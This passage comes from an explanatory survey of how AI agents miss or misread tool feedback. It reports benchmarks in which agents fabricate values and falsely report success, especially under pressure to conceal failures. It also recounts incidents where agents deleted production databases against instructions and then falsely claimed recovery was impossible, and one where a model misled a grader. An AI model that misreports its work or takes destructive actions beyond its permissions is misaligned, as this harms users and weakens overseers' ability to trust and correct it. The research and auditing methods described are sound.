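- **Tools.** Adding a file-editing tool to the plain command line improved success on SWE-Bench but made agents less likely to use the solution. In one harness, the share of gpt-oss-120b runs that used it fell from 17.4% to 11.3%. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with an editor start editing before they have looked around.
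- **Prompts.** With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b used the file in 23.1% of Terminal-Bench runs. An instruction to explore first raised this to 29.3%, and an instruction to investigate every file it found raised it to 37.1%. The figures in the table come from that last prompt, so even agents with explicit orders to look often didn't.
- **Narrow training.** One copy of Command A Reasoning trained on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of terminal tasks. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained copy solved more tasks at the first attempt (44.2% against 34.5%) but used the solution command less (3.7% against 6.3%). Over ten attempts, the broadly trained copy solved slightly more tasks.

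Three attempts to train agents to respond to contrary evidence failed, including one that removed files during a run and later put them back. Engländer and colleagues suggest that the model learns to look for what it expects because tool results nearly always fit the plan in successful training runs. Lv and colleagues gave much the same explanation for their supervised model.

### Inattention or scruples

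An agent might see a file called solution.sh and not open it because using it would be cheating. Engländer and colleagues tested two related explanations. In runs where an agent saw the solution but didn't use it, a judge model read what the agent wrote in the next three turns. The judge found no agents that suspected a trap, and at most 4.9% that said they preferred their own approach.

The judge had no category for agents that thought the file was off limits. It might have classified them as preferring their own approach, or as mentioning the solution without investigating it. The second group made up 44.6% of gpt-oss-120b's cases on Terminal-Bench. In another 50%, the agent didn't mention the file at all, and on SWE-Bench this was true of nearly all cases. An agent that didn't mention the file may have overlooked it, but it may also have had a reason for ignoring it that it never wrote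 down.

Renaming the file gives better evidence. When the solution was in README.md, gpt-oss-120b opened it in 37.5% of Terminal-Bench runs, compared with 37.1% for solution.sh. Opening a README isn't cheating, so concern about cheating can't explain why the agent left README.md closed. The word "solution" could still have attracted some agents and deterred an equal number. In a further test, the agent received a message when it first saw solution.sh, asking it to consider whether anything it had observed was relevant. Use of the file rose to 53.3%, although the message gave no permission to use it. Telling the agent outright to run the file raised use to 95%, but that instruction both directed its attention to the file and gave it permission.

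Inattention therefore probably explains much of the gap on Terminal-Bench. This explanation is less certain for AppWorld, where the use rate is close to zero, the help text openly offers the answer, and Engländer and colleagues report no version with a neutral name.

A solution file also doesn't contradict anything the agent believes, and the agent can ignore it and still do the task properly. A fairer test for the invoice agent would include a maintainer's note, "amount is now in cents", in the tool's help text. Any honest worker would use that note, and an agent that ignores it will send wrong invoices.

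### Right answers after wrong evidence

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, began with runs in which agents had correctly answered questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The experimenters replaced one tool result that the answer depended on with a corrupted version, then let the agent continue with working tools. They did this in 3,175 runs with three models and six kinds of corruption.

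Agents still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of judged runs. In 54.8% of judged runs, they did so without acknowledging that the earlier result was wrong, which amounts to more than six in ten recoveries. GPT-4.1 recovered 94% to 98% of the time, compared with 71% to 78% for Llama 3.3 70B. Agents often noticed when a result was missing or obviously irrelevant, but they usually missed results that were fluent but false.

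When an agent recovers silently, giving the right answer without mentioning the false fact, it may have found the right fact in a later search and never compared the two, or known the answer from training. The experiment also used only questions that the agent had already answered correctly, which makes recovery more likely. Even if the agent did notice and reject the false fact, its silence is a problem because the user doesn't learn that one of the sources is unreliable.

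Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested much newer models and separated the models' use of evidence from their prior knowledge. Each of the 18 multiple-choice questions came with a set of biological data. Zhang and Li made one version of the data without the evidence for the correct answer and another in which the evidence pointed to a different answer. They confirmed every edit with a statistic chosen in advance.

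| Model | Correct with the data | Correct with no data | Reported that evidence was missing | Followed reversed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 41% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 31% | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 31% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 31% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 37% | 63% |

In one run, the question was which gene identifies a certain type of cell, and Zhang and Li had deleted the answer, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noted that PECAM1 was absent, then chose it as "the only option left". In 84% of the Claude models' runs where the agent reported missing evidence, it still gave the original answer. This was partly because the format required the agent to choose something. Adding the option "the provided data are insufficient" cut the credit for such answers by more than half.

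Reversed evidence is a harder test because it supports a definite answer. The Claude models gave that answer in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Most of the runs that kept it never mentioned a conflict, so they showed no sign of the doubt a careful scientist might have about data that contradict established biology.

Prior knowledge seems to be the main reason agents carry on despite contrary evidence. On ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a meaningless code. The Claude models' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, while their accuracy with data barely changed. The models followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. They could read the data, and did so when they had no remembered answer to rely on. The invoice agent's learned belief that "amount" means dollars could interfere in the same way.

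Agents shouldn't accept every observation either. *ToolGate* (2026) examined agents that use tools to answer questions about images. In 309 cases, the agent's answer was right before the tool call and the tool's output was wrong. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of those cases (13.9%).

### Beliefs that outlast the observation

Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn’t Believing*, tried to measure an agent's belief before and after an observation. Their agents did household tasks in a text world, and sometimes saw an object, such as a knife on a table, and then reasoned as if they still had to find it. The experimenters stopped the run at three points and asked a yes-or-no question about the object. They took the model's belief to be

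belief = (score for "yes" − score for "no") − the same difference when the question stands alone

where a score is the number the model computes for a possible next token. The subtraction removes any general tendency to answer yes or no to that question.

In 100 cases of such neglect, the agents had no strong belief before they acted, but formed a strong, wrong one after acting and before seeing the result. Seeing the result moved the belief slightly toward the truth, but it remained wrong. When the experimenters added a correct description of the situation to the context, the belief became correct and the agents succeeded at more of the tasks. The expectation the agents formed when they acted had apparently outweighed the result.

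Neglect was also more common in failed runs. Among agents trained by imitation, it appeared in 77% of failed runs and 7% of successful ones. Among untrained agents, it appeared in 20% of failed runs and 10% of successful ones. Some of the difference could be because failed runs tend to last longer, so agents have more chances to neglect evidence. The trained models in the study had only 1.7 and 3 billion parameters.

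*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in larger models doing scientific work. The agents, built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, did tasks such as identifying the ions in an unknown solution. A model labeled each step of a run as, for example, a hypothesis, a piece of evidence or an updated belief. In 68% of runs, the agent at least once obtained a result and went on without using it. In 71% it never updated a belief, and in 26% it revised a belief because evidence had refuted it.

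Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* misstates the last figure when it says agents used contradictory evidence to change their output "only 26 percent of the time". The 26% is a share of all runs, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent, so the share of refutations that led to a revision could be much higher. The 68% is also hard to interpret. Unused results were most common in routine workflows (82% of runs), where agents performed best, and least common in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%). Many of the unused results in routine work probably didn't need a response. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, also assigned the labels.

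### When trying again is reasonable

Persistence is sometimes correct, because a passing fault clears by itself. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the invoice tool has changed for good, in which case every call fails. If it hasn't changed, each call still has a 20% chance of failing through a passing fault, independently of the other calls. After *n* failures in a row, Bayes' rule gives

P(lasting change) = 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ⁿ)

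The next call works only if there is no lasting change and no new temporary fault, so its chance of success is 0.8 × (1 − P).

| Failures in a row | Chance of a lasting change | Chance that the next call works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 76% |
| 1 | 21% | 63% |
| 2 | 57% | 35% |
| 3 | 87% | 11% |

Whether to retry also depends on how much effort it takes. If reading the tool's documentation would always solve the problem, retrying first is worthwhile when the effort of a retry, as a fraction of the effort of reading, is less than the chance that the next call works. After one failure, a retry that takes half as much effort as reading is worthwhile. After three, it has to take less than about a ninth as much.

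These estimates depend heavily on the assumptions. Real faults often cluster, because an outage affects many calls in a row. If a passing fault makes the next call fail 80% of the time, three quick failures raise the chance of a lasting change only to 29%, and the agent should wait before trying again. If the agent has just read that the maintainers updated the tool, it might start with a 50% chance of a lasting change, and a single failure raises that to 83%.

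The harness may also have already retried the call. Woo and colleagues describe a plugin for Google's agent toolkit that retries a failed tool call up to three times. If the original call and all three retries fail, the chance of a lasting change is 97%. An agent that sees only one error message for all four failures would underestimate that chance.

The wording of an error is also evidence of what went wrong. In ScrambleToolBench, retrying after a timeout was almost always right, because timeouts came only from random faults, never from a tool having moved, and didn't count against the agent's action limit. When random faults were the only complication, Claude Sonnet 5 retried immediately after 71.8% of timeouts and GPT-5.4 after 47.3%, while GPT-OSS 20B never did. Toh and colleagues found that weaker models often abandoned tools that still worked, the opposite of perseveration.

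Models may not weigh evidence as Bayes' rule requires. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain asked Llama 3.1 70B for its beliefs about an opponent's poker hand. Its beliefs changed three to six times too much, and the changes had almost no correlation (about 0.06) with the strength of the evidence. No comparable measurement exists for a current model that decides whether to retry a tool.

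Agents may sometimes repeat a call for reasons that have little to do with how they weigh evidence. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that agents made the same call with the same arguments at least three times in a row in 12.4% of one model's runs and 28.9% of another's. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) suggests that the record of a failed call can itself lead to repetition. The record contains the exact text of the call, and in small models this text made the same call more likely to come next, despite the error message beside it. Telling the model not to repeat itself didn't help. Deleting the failed attempt was even worse, because it restored the context that had produced the failure.

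The calculation also leaves out the risk of a duplicate invoice when a call succeeds but returns a timeout. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a tool wrapper that checks whether the action has already taken effect before allowing a retry.

Another safeguard is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the server recognize a repeated request and carry it out only once, provided the agent sends the same key again. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) offered agents the valid key together with a second one. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra reused the valid key in all 40 of their decisions. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 39 of 40 when the second key was called an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key".

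## Checking whether the agent reports failure truthfully

An agent that has billed a client twice after a timeout can still end its run with the message "Invoice sent". Many users read only that last message, so the mistake stays hidden until somebody compares it with the log.

### Auditing a report claim by claim

An auditor lists every claim in the agent's report that can be checked against the log, looks for an observation that supports each one, and marks the unsupported claims. Suppose the invoice agent ends with this message: "I checked the client's address and billed them $120. They have received the invoice by email. My first attempt failed because the server was down."

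| Claim | Closest observation in the log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent checked the address | None | No evidence |
| It created an invoice | "status ok, invoice 88" | Supported |
| The invoice is for $120 | "total 1.20" | Contradicted |
| The client has received it | "message queued" | Claims more than the evidence shows |
| The server was down | "timeout" | Claims more than the evidence shows |

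Only what the tools returned counts as support. If the agent wrote "the total is 120.00" halfway through the run, that statement is also a claim to check.

The observation must also fit the claim. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, asked whether the evidence had the same scope, conditions and version as the claim. In one session, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested an older version.

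A claim isn't false just because it wasn't tested. Yang and colleagues call a claim unfaithful if the evidence contradicts it or if it clearly goes beyond what the log establishes. They leave it unresolved if the log doesn't contain enough evidence to decide. An auditor should decide beforehand whether the normal effect of a command counts as evidence. For example, one agent reported that installing some packages had created a file. The log showed that the file was missing beforehand and that the installation succeeded, but nobody checked for the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted the claim, but an automated detector flagged it.

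### What coding agents misreport

Yang and colleagues audited 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37%) and three or more in 57. The true share could be higher, because they didn't count unresolved claims as unfaithful. The developers had all chosen to publish their logs, so their sessions may not be typical.

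To see what kinds of false claims agents make, Yang and colleagues examined a separate set of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Some claims fit more than one type.

| Type | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69%) | The agent reported "Done" after 225 tests passed, but it had pushed the change to the wrong repository |
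| Misreported observations | 45 (13%) | It reported "All clean" from a line of output that showed only that a check had run |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12%) | It blamed one audio component for silent playback, although no test had isolated that component |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8%) | It credited a new fix with the health check of an older version |

Overstated success is probably less common than these shares suggest, because users notice when a promised feature doesn't work but may never find out that an explanation was wrong.

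The detector, FaithDetector, uses GPT-6 Astra to do the same kind of audit. It receives the report and the log up to that point, picks out the claims, compares each with the log and gives its evidence. Its instructions draw on the four types in the table. Yang and colleagues compared it with a baseline in which GPT-6 Astra could search the same log but was only asked, in one line, to find unfaithful claims. The published scores imply that, of 2,356 claims, 484 were unfaithful. FaithDetector caught 421 of these and raised 42 false alarms, while the baseline caught 289 and raised 78.

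A current model with detailed instructions can therefore do much of the auditing, but it misses about one in eight unfaithful claims. The human labels may also contain some of the same errors as the detector's.

### Three causes of a false report

An agent may falsely report success because it didn't notice the failure, because it noticed the failure but left it out of the report, or because it inferred success from a partial check. Researchers can often infer the likely cause from the log, and they can test that explanation by rerunning the agent with one change.

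| Cause | What the log usually shows | A rerun that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent didn't notice the failure | No remark about it and no action in response | Return the same failure with an error status and see whether the report becomes truthful |
| It noticed and left the failure out | A remark, retry or workaround that the report omits | Remove any pressure to report success |
| It inferred success from a partial check | A check that passed but covers less than the claim | Add the result of a full check to the context |

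If the invoice agent never mentions the total of 1.20, it probably missed it. If it wrote "odd, this should be 120.00" during the run, it left something it knew out of its report. If it looked up the invoice, saw that it existed and reported that the billing was correct, it relied on a partial check.

The log isn't conclusive, because an agent can notice a problem without writing anything about it. The agent's answer when asked afterwards whether anything failed is also weak evidence, since the question may prompt it to recheck a result it had overlooked.

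In 56 of the 339 claims that Yang and colleagues classified, the coding agent treated a real edit or an intermediate check as proof that something worked. One agent tested a plugin's startup with a mock client, which took 19 milliseconds, and told the user that the plugin should start normally. It hung when the user tried it. A truthful report would have said that the plugin started with a mock client and that nobody had tried it in the real program yet.

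### When the tool doesn't signal the failure

Sethi and Kenzhebayev tested what a model tells the user when a lookup fails. Their benchmark has 1,024 items, divided evenly among 16 fictional business systems, such as banking and inventory, and eight types of failure. Each item asks for an exact value that only the tool can supply. The model has to call the tool, and every call returns the same unusable result.

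A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave each response one of four labels. In the examples below, the user asked for an account balance and the tool returned "#Zx!!" with the status "ok".

| Label | Example response |
|---|---|
| Honest report | The model withholds the balance and explains that the service returned an unreadable value |
| Unfaithful refusal | "I am not able to access account balances," although the tool exists for that purpose |
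| Hedged answer | "The balance appears to be #Zx!!, though this may be corrupted" |
| Fabrication | "The current balance is $4,182.30," or "The current balance is #Zx!!" |

Unfaithful refusals and fabrications count as dishonest. The main analysis covers the 688 items that ask for something within the tool's stated purpose, because a refusal on the other items might be truthful. The table gives the percentage of dishonest responses from the main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The neutral prompt only described the task, while the deployment prompt also told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned.

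| Failure | Status | Neutral prompt | Deployment prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | ok | 30.2 | 45.3 |
| Corrupted value | ok | 16.3 | 23.3 |
| Outdated or expired value | ok | 7.0 | 18.6 |
| Needed field missing | ok | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| Empty result | ok | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Response cut off before the value | ok | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| Server error | error | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Timeout | error | 1.2 | 0.0 |
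| All failures | | 10.17 | 14.10 |

The 45.3% fabrication rate includes both invented values and placeholders repeated as if they were the answer. Few users would mistake "[REDACTED]" for a balance, so an invented balance is much more dangerous, and a tester should count the two separately.

Sethi and Kenzhebayev then added an instruction to the deployment prompt that required the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering. The share of dishonest responses fell from 14.10% (97 responses) to 0.87% (6 responses). An instruction to verify the result, without naming a way to report failure, lowered the rate only to 6.54%. Sethi and Kenzhebayev conclude that the model needs an explicit alternative to answering. However, the retrieval-status instruction also lists what counts as a failure, including empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable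 text. These are nearly the same failures as in the benchmark, so the list may account for part of the improvement.

The status line also helped with the standard prompts of three agent frameworks, though less. The dishonest rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% with CrewAI's prompt, from 13.4% to 3.6% with LlamaIndex's and from 12.1% to 5.8% with smolagents'. Software can read the line. A missing line is also a warning, since 46% to 49% of the responses without one were fabrications.

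However, every tool call in the benchmark fails, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would get a perfect score. Anyone who adopts the status line should also test it on calls that work. The status line may also not help with the invoice. A total of 1.20 is readable and has the right format, so an agent that doesn't compare it with the requested $120 will probably write "OK".

The results for signalled failures suggest that Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely hides a failure it has recognized. It probably gave most of its false answers because it didn't check whether the returned value was usable, although it could check this when the prompt required it.

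The status-line results all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. Sethi and Kenzhebayev also tested three other models, with fewer prompts. Switching from the neutral prompt to the deployment prompt raised the fabrication rate by 17.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 15.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 6.2 for gpt-oss-120b. An instruction to verify the result lowered the rate for all three, significantly for two.

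### Visible failures under pressure

An agent can also claim success when the failure is plain to see. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, such as when an attachment was missing or a test program had crashed. Each model received only the user's request and the record of the failure. Human annotators marked whether its response claimed a success that the evidence couldn't support.

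They compared three sets of instructions. The baseline asked for an accurate and helpful answer. The second also prohibited unsupported claims and told the model to disclose the limitation. The third, which they call an evidence contract, required four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. The table gives the percentage of responses that falsely claimed success.

| Model | Baseline | Instruction to disclose | Evidence contract |
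|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5 | 20.5 | 2.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| All six | 22.8 | 9.3 | 0.8 |

Sethi and Kenzhebayev found almost no dishonesty after signalled failures, and the baseline rates are probably higher because of pressure from the user. One-fifth of the tasks were neutral, and the rest implied an expected answer, stressed urgency, forced a choice between options or asked the agent to conceal the failure. For Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Nemotron Super 3, the baseline rate was 85% on forced-choice tasks and close to zero on the neutral, urgent and expected-answer tasks. The three models averaged 28.5% overall, so their rate on the concealment tasks can't have been above 57.5%.

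These models nearly always reported a visible failure truthfully when they weren't under pressure to choose or conceal. Under such pressure, they often made claims that the failure ruled out, so they are unlikely to have missed it. Zhang and Li's multiple-choice questions had a similar effect, since agents that reported that evidence was missing still picked an answer. The comparison isn't exact, because each kind of pressure was tested on different tasks.

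Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest baseline rate and Llama 3.1 8B the lowest, so more capable models aren't necessarily more honest. This may be because capable models are better at following instructions, including an instruction to hide a failure. Sonnet 5 also improved the most when the instructions asked for disclosure.

The evidence contract raised the share of useful responses from 74.9% to 98.8%, so the models didn't become honest simply by refusing to help. But like the status line, it hasn't been tested with working tools. The annotators could tell which responses used the contract from its four fields, which may have affected their judgments.

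### Reports before the task is finished

Some harnesses rely on the agent's own report to decide whether to continue a task. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a telecom task that required a connection speed of at least 200 megabits per second. The agent measured 27.5, declared the task done, and the harness stopped.

The researchers tested the agent's reports of its own progress on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The agent had to end each message with a tag that gave its stage: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. They worked out the correct tag by replaying the conversation and reading the state of the simulated system.

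GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave a correct tag more than 90% of the time before acting and about 88% of the time after finishing, but only 6% to 12% of the time in between. Most of their wrong tags in the middle were for a stage they had already passed, which would make a harness continue unnecessarily but wouldn't hide unfinished work. For the five models that did worst in the middle of a task, 10% to 18% of the wrong tags there indicated completion too early.

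Newer models had the opposite weakness. When the researchers ignored a formatting error that affected all its tags, GPT-6 Astra was right in 100% of its mid-task reports but only 48% of those after completion. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also did worse after completion, and every wrong tag from the three models at that stage understated their progress. Some of these tags may not be real mistakes, since an agent that has fixed a phone line might reasonably wait for the customer to confirm that it works before calling the job complete.

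In a separate test with scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues removed a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. Across nine models, the rate of false completion reports rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. The task was still unfinished, but an agent that reported completion could have meant that its own part was done. To avoid this ambiguity, the invoice agent should report separately whether it has finished its own work and whether the client has been billed correctly.

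### Tasks that the agent cannot do

An agent can avoid a false report by recognizing at the start that it lacks a necessary tool. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,036 tasks to test this. The researchers collected successful runs by GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, identified the tools that all three models had used, and removed them. Before starting, the agent had to judge whether the task was feasible and answer "STOP" if it wasn't.

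The nine models tested wrongly continued on 23.5% (GPT-5.5) to 73.9% (Qwen3.5 9B) of these tasks on average. Splitting the work between a planner and an executor greatly lowered the rate, to 2.6% with Qwen3.5 122B as planner and GPT-OSS 120B as executor. Cheng and colleagues suggest that listing the necessary capabilities in a plan reveals that a tool is missing.

They also report that agents completed many of the impossible tasks correctly. They checked 100 of these cases by hand, and in 91 the agent had answered without calling any of the required tools. They suspect the models had memorized answers from public benchmarks. An agent might also have done a simple calculation itself, since the people who checked the tasks asked only whether another tool could replace the missing one.

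The number of correct completions is doubtful, though. For every model, it equals the number of tasks on which the agent wrongly continued. GPT-5.5, for example, continued on 223 tasks and is reported to have completed all 223 correctly. The counts therefore probably include every continued task, whether or not the answer was right. A claim audit avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. If the agent reports a balance and the log contains no lookup, the claim is unsupported even if the balance is correct.

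### What developers report about newer models

Developers publish some results on honesty in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of coding work 4.6% of the time on one test, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the card also documents problems in everyday use. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a summary of the card's findings from 886 internal sessions, Mythos 5 skipped checks that required almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

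Later models have not improved in every respect. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often follows system prompts that ask it to assert something it knows is false. This resembles the concealment tasks in *Failure-Transparent Agents*. An update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that not observing failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

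A fluent explanation can also mislead the auditor. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by the outside tester peralice, describes runs in which an automated grader accused Claude Fable 5.2 of cheating. The model explained its work so convincingly that the grader seemed to be wrong. A closer look showed that the numbers the model claimed to have used differed from those in its code, in ways that changed what the solution did. Peralice calls these findings, which come from a few days of work, tentative.

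None of these results shows how often Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra falsely claims success in general. Anyone who plans to rely on either model can measure this on their own tasks by mixing signalled and unsignalled failures with working calls and checking every final report against the log.

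## Tracing deployed accidents to missed or misread feedback

Comparing an agent's report with its log can also help explain an accident. Between July 2025 and September 2026, several users reported that coding agents had destroyed their files or databases. Many of these losses had several causes, though the agent got most of the blame in headlines. In one case, the agent noticed the damage within minutes and reported it.

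### Reconstructing the sequence

Suppose the invoice agent has sent 40 clients invoices for a hundredth of what they owe. An investigator can work through the log in five steps:

1. List the agent's actions and the observations it received, in order. Leave out explanations that anyone gave later, including the agent.
2. Write down the assumption behind the harmful action. Here it is that "amount" means dollars.
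3. Find the first observation that contradicted this assumption, such as the first "total 1.20".
4. Check whether the agent could see that observation, whether the tool flagged it as a failure, and whether the agent's next actions responded to it.
5. Separate the damage that came before the observation from the damage that came after. If the first invoice returned "total 1.20", noticing it could have prevented the other 39. If all 40 went out before any total came back, noticing could have prevented none.

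The model writes the agent's explanation after the accident, often in reply to an angry user, so it isn't a record of what happened. Programmers argued about the value of such explanations in a Hacker News thread mirrored on frontpage. One pointed out that the model can read parts of its context that some interfaces hide from the user. Another replied that a model will also explain things it never did if the user invents a history and asks about it. An investigator can use the explanation to find relevant lines in the log, but should base the conclusion on those lines.

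Other causes need their own questions, and one accident can have all four of these:

| Possible cause | Question to ask | What it would look like for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Missed feedback | Did the agent receive contrary evidence before the damage and carry on? | It read "total 1.20" and billed the next client the same way |
| Excess permissions | Could the agent do harm that its task never required? | It could delete client records |
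| Wrong target | Did the action affect something other than what the agent intended? | It billed another client with the same name |
| Missing backup | Was the damage impossible to undo? | Nobody could cancel an invoice after it went out |

### The Gemini CLI file loss

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the files to a new folder. The sequence of events below combines WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) with details from the Hacker News thread.

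| Agent's action | What followed |
|---|---|
| It ran mkdir, the command that creates a folder, to make one beside the current folder | It went on as if the new folder existed |
| It ran one command to move everything there | The files left the original folder, but the subfolders stayed |
| It tried to move the subfolders separately | The original folder ended up empty |
| It tried to undo the moves after Gupta couldn't find the new folder | It could not find the files |

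Gupta concluded that mkdir had failed. He reasoned that because the destination folder did not exist, Windows had given every file the same new name, and each file overwrote the previous one. WinBuzzer calls the core fault a missing "read-after-write" check, meaning the agent never confirmed that the folder existed.

This explanation is less certain than most retellings suggest. Gupta wrote that he knew almost nothing about Windows commands and had prepared the analysis with AI. In the thread on frontpage, one programmer objected that Windows refuses to move several files onto one file name. Another said that Windows would have created the missing folder. A third noted that repeated overwriting should have left one file with the folder's name, but the output showed no such file. The agent wrote only that mkdir "likely failed silently", according to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's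 Files*, which summarizes a Mashable report. Google did not respond to Mashable's questions.

Whether the agent missed any feedback depends on what mkdir returned. If it returned an error, the agent overlooked a signalled failure. If it returned nothing unusual, the agent had no contradiction to notice at that point and failed to check. The leftover subfolders don't show which happened, because the command the agent used moves only files, even when the destination exists. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* links to Gupta's bug report and to a purported log of the full session. The most important lines in the log are mkdir's output and its exit code, the number that indicates whether a command succeeded.

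A harness can mark a failed command as successful. In *Cursor fails to use mv*, a forum thread about the coding agent Cursor, a user complains that commands failed inside a sandbox but appeared as successes. The output in the user's example contains a syntax error. An investigator therefore has to establish what the harness sent to the model, which may differ from what the user saw.

The agent's failure to check is easier to establish. It moved what seem to have been Gupta's only copies of the files to a location that it said its security restrictions prevented it from searching. Copying the files first would have avoided the loss, and a small change to the command might have too. One programmer in the thread showed that Windows rejects a move to a nonexistent folder if the destination ends in a backslash. The backslash makes the command depend on the agent's assumption that the folder exists,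 so a wrong assumption produces an error instead of a silent failure.

Some accounts mix this accident with unrelated problems. The OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), an AI-generated database entry, combines the lost files with a security flaw that let attackers steal data. A reader of the entry might conclude that Google's security patch also fixed the cause of Gupta's loss.

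### The Replit database deletion

In the same month, an AI agent on Replit, a platform for building software through chat, deleted a database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The database belonged to an app that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. According to SaaStr, the agent "panicked" after its database queries came back empty and then ran destructive commands.

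An empty result contradicts the expectation that a database holds over a thousand records. If this account is right, the agent noticed the contradiction but responded badly, so it misread the feedback rather than missing it. SaaStr doesn't explain why the queries returned nothing. The agent could have searched the wrong table, connected to the wrong database or found that the records were already gone. A query that listed the tables and counted their rows would have helped distinguish these explanations without changing any data.

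The evidence for this sequence is also weak. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the agent itself used the word "panicked" when Lemkin questioned it. Without the original queries and commands, nobody can tell whether the empty results led to the deletion or the agent connected the two afterwards.

Other causes are better documented. Replit used one database for preview, testing and production, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Lemkin's team had assumed that the live data was separate, so the people were wrong about the environment too. With separate databases, the same reaction to an empty query would have destroyed only test data. The agent also ignored Lemkin's order to make no changes, which was a failure to follow instructions rather than a failure to notice feedback.

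After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation about backups. Its claim was therefore probably not based on any observation, and believing it could have made a recoverable loss permanent. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that with hindsight he would have challenged the agent's statements about the deletion.

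Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate development and production databases, better rollbacks and a planning-only mode. SaaStr adds that the agent now has access to the documentation. These changes limit the damage and may prevent the false claim about recovery, but none of them would help the agent interpret an empty query result.

### Wrong repairs and wrong targets

In April 2026 a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) quotes the agent's explanation to the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent wrote that it had acted on its own to "fix" a credential mismatch, and that it should have asked first or found a harmless solution.

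By its own account, the agent noticed that its credentials didn't match and then chose a destructive repair, so this case doesn't show missed feedback. The case resembles the runs in AGNI's tests where agents changed their strategy without diagnosing the cause. The agent also had enough access to delete the database without anyone's approval. The agent may have ignored a warning in those nine seconds, but Mallett's article includes no tool output that would show this.

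*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) uses a developer's Reddit post to reconstruct a July 2026 accident in which an agent noticed the problem too late. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a website's live database and let it run commands by itself. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of databases, to compare two versions of that structure. For this comparison, Prisma needs a "shadow" database, a disposable one that it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the address of the shadow database.

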